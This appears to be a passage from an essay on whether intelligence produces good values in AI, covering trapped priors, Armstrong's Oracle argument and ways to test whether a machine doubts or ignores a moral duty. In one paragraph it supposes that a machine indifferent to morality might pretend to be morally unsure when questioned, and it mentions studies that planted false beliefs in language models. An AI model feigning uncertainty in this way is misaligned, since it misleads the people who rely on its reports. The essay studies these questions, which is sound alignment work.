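A machine that knows it has a duty but is indifferent to it won't respond to arguments for the duty, because it already accepts their conclusion. A machine that doubts the duty also won't respond if it has a trapped prior or correctly judges that the arguments are no evidence. It is therefore hard to tell why a machine wasn't persuaded, but if the arguments do persuade it, doubt was at least part of the problem.

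Another test is to offer to tell the machine, from a source it trusts, whether the duty is real. Suppose it can gain 10 paperclips by hurting one animal. The doubting machine expects this to be worth 9 paperclips after allowing for the possible wrong. If it could first learn the answer for certain, it would have a 99.9% chance of going ahead and would expect 9.99 paperclips. It should therefore give up to 0.99 of a paperclip for the answer, while the indifferent machine should give up nothing. This test might also expose a trapped prior, if the machine rejected ordinary arguments but still trusted such a source.

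Researchers might also examine a machine's internal activity for signs that it represents the duty as real, as they have done with factual beliefs. Asking the machine is less reliable, because one that didn't care about morality might gain by pretending to be unsure. Researchers would also need to rule out other possibilities, such as that the machine is an updateless agent that knows its duty and cares about it but keeps to an earlier commitment.

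### Must, usually, or more likely

People who say that intelligence leads to good values may mean that it must, that it usually will, or that it makes good values more likely in minds trained on human culture. Trapped priors have different implications for each claim.

The claim that knowing moral truths must change a reasoner's goals is the easiest to refute, because one possible exception is enough. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims, for example, that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whatever its designers want. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues against the idea that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers would try to give a machine their own goals and guard against drift. If goals did converge this way, nearly all such attempts would fail, even when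 the designers foresaw the danger.

Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent machine with any goal. The machine would ask the Oracle what to do next and do it, so the pair would be a superintelligence with that goal. A believer in convergence could reply that the Oracle would refuse to help with a bad goal, but would then have to explain why nobody could build an Oracle that answered regardless of the goal.

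A trapped prior could prevent a reasoner from ever believing a moral truth. The reasoner would then not acquire the motive that the belief would bring, even if universalist internalism is true.

None of this refutes the claim that intelligence usually produces good values. Critics of Armstrong object that he refutes only the strongest version of convergence, which leaves open how likely a hostile superintelligence is. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, had a modest aim that fits this criticism. Armstrong wrote that it would succeed if people who expect a clever AI to find the right morality were forced to give positive arguments for that view. Most developers want machines that are safe for people, so the machines they build won't be a random sample of all possible minds.

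Showing that a trap is possible doesn't show how common traps are. Leike and Hutter designed their dogmatic prior to create a trap, and the researchers who planted false beliefs in language models chose those beliefs in advance. Nobody knows how often ordinary training traps a belief about morality. But even without traps, reasoners' values could often differ. If moral truths make no difference to what anyone observes, reasoners will keep the moral priors they started with, and their agreement will depend on how similar those priors were.

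That makes the claim about minds trained on human culture the most plausible of the three, because such minds would start from similar material. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on evolutionary grounds that intelligence and values are not absolutely separate. Machines have not evolved as people did, but they learn from what people write. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* notes that GPT-4 could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. By Dung's distinction, this is much stronger evidence of an ability than of a goal. People may easily confuse the two, since *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that they infer moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

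The evidence from human history is anecdotal. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists able scientists who did or supported terrible things, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. And many of the scientists who fled Germany were Jewish, so they would have had to leave whatever their moral insight.

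Trapped priors could make shared values more likely in AI systems with the same training. Suppose developers trained several systems only on the writings of a society that took slavery for granted, and all acquired a trapped belief that slavery is acceptable. The systems would agree with each other, and better arguments would not change that belief. Researchers could test what intelligence contributes to agreement by training systems on the writings of different cultures and checking whether the more capable ones agreed more about values than the less capable ones.
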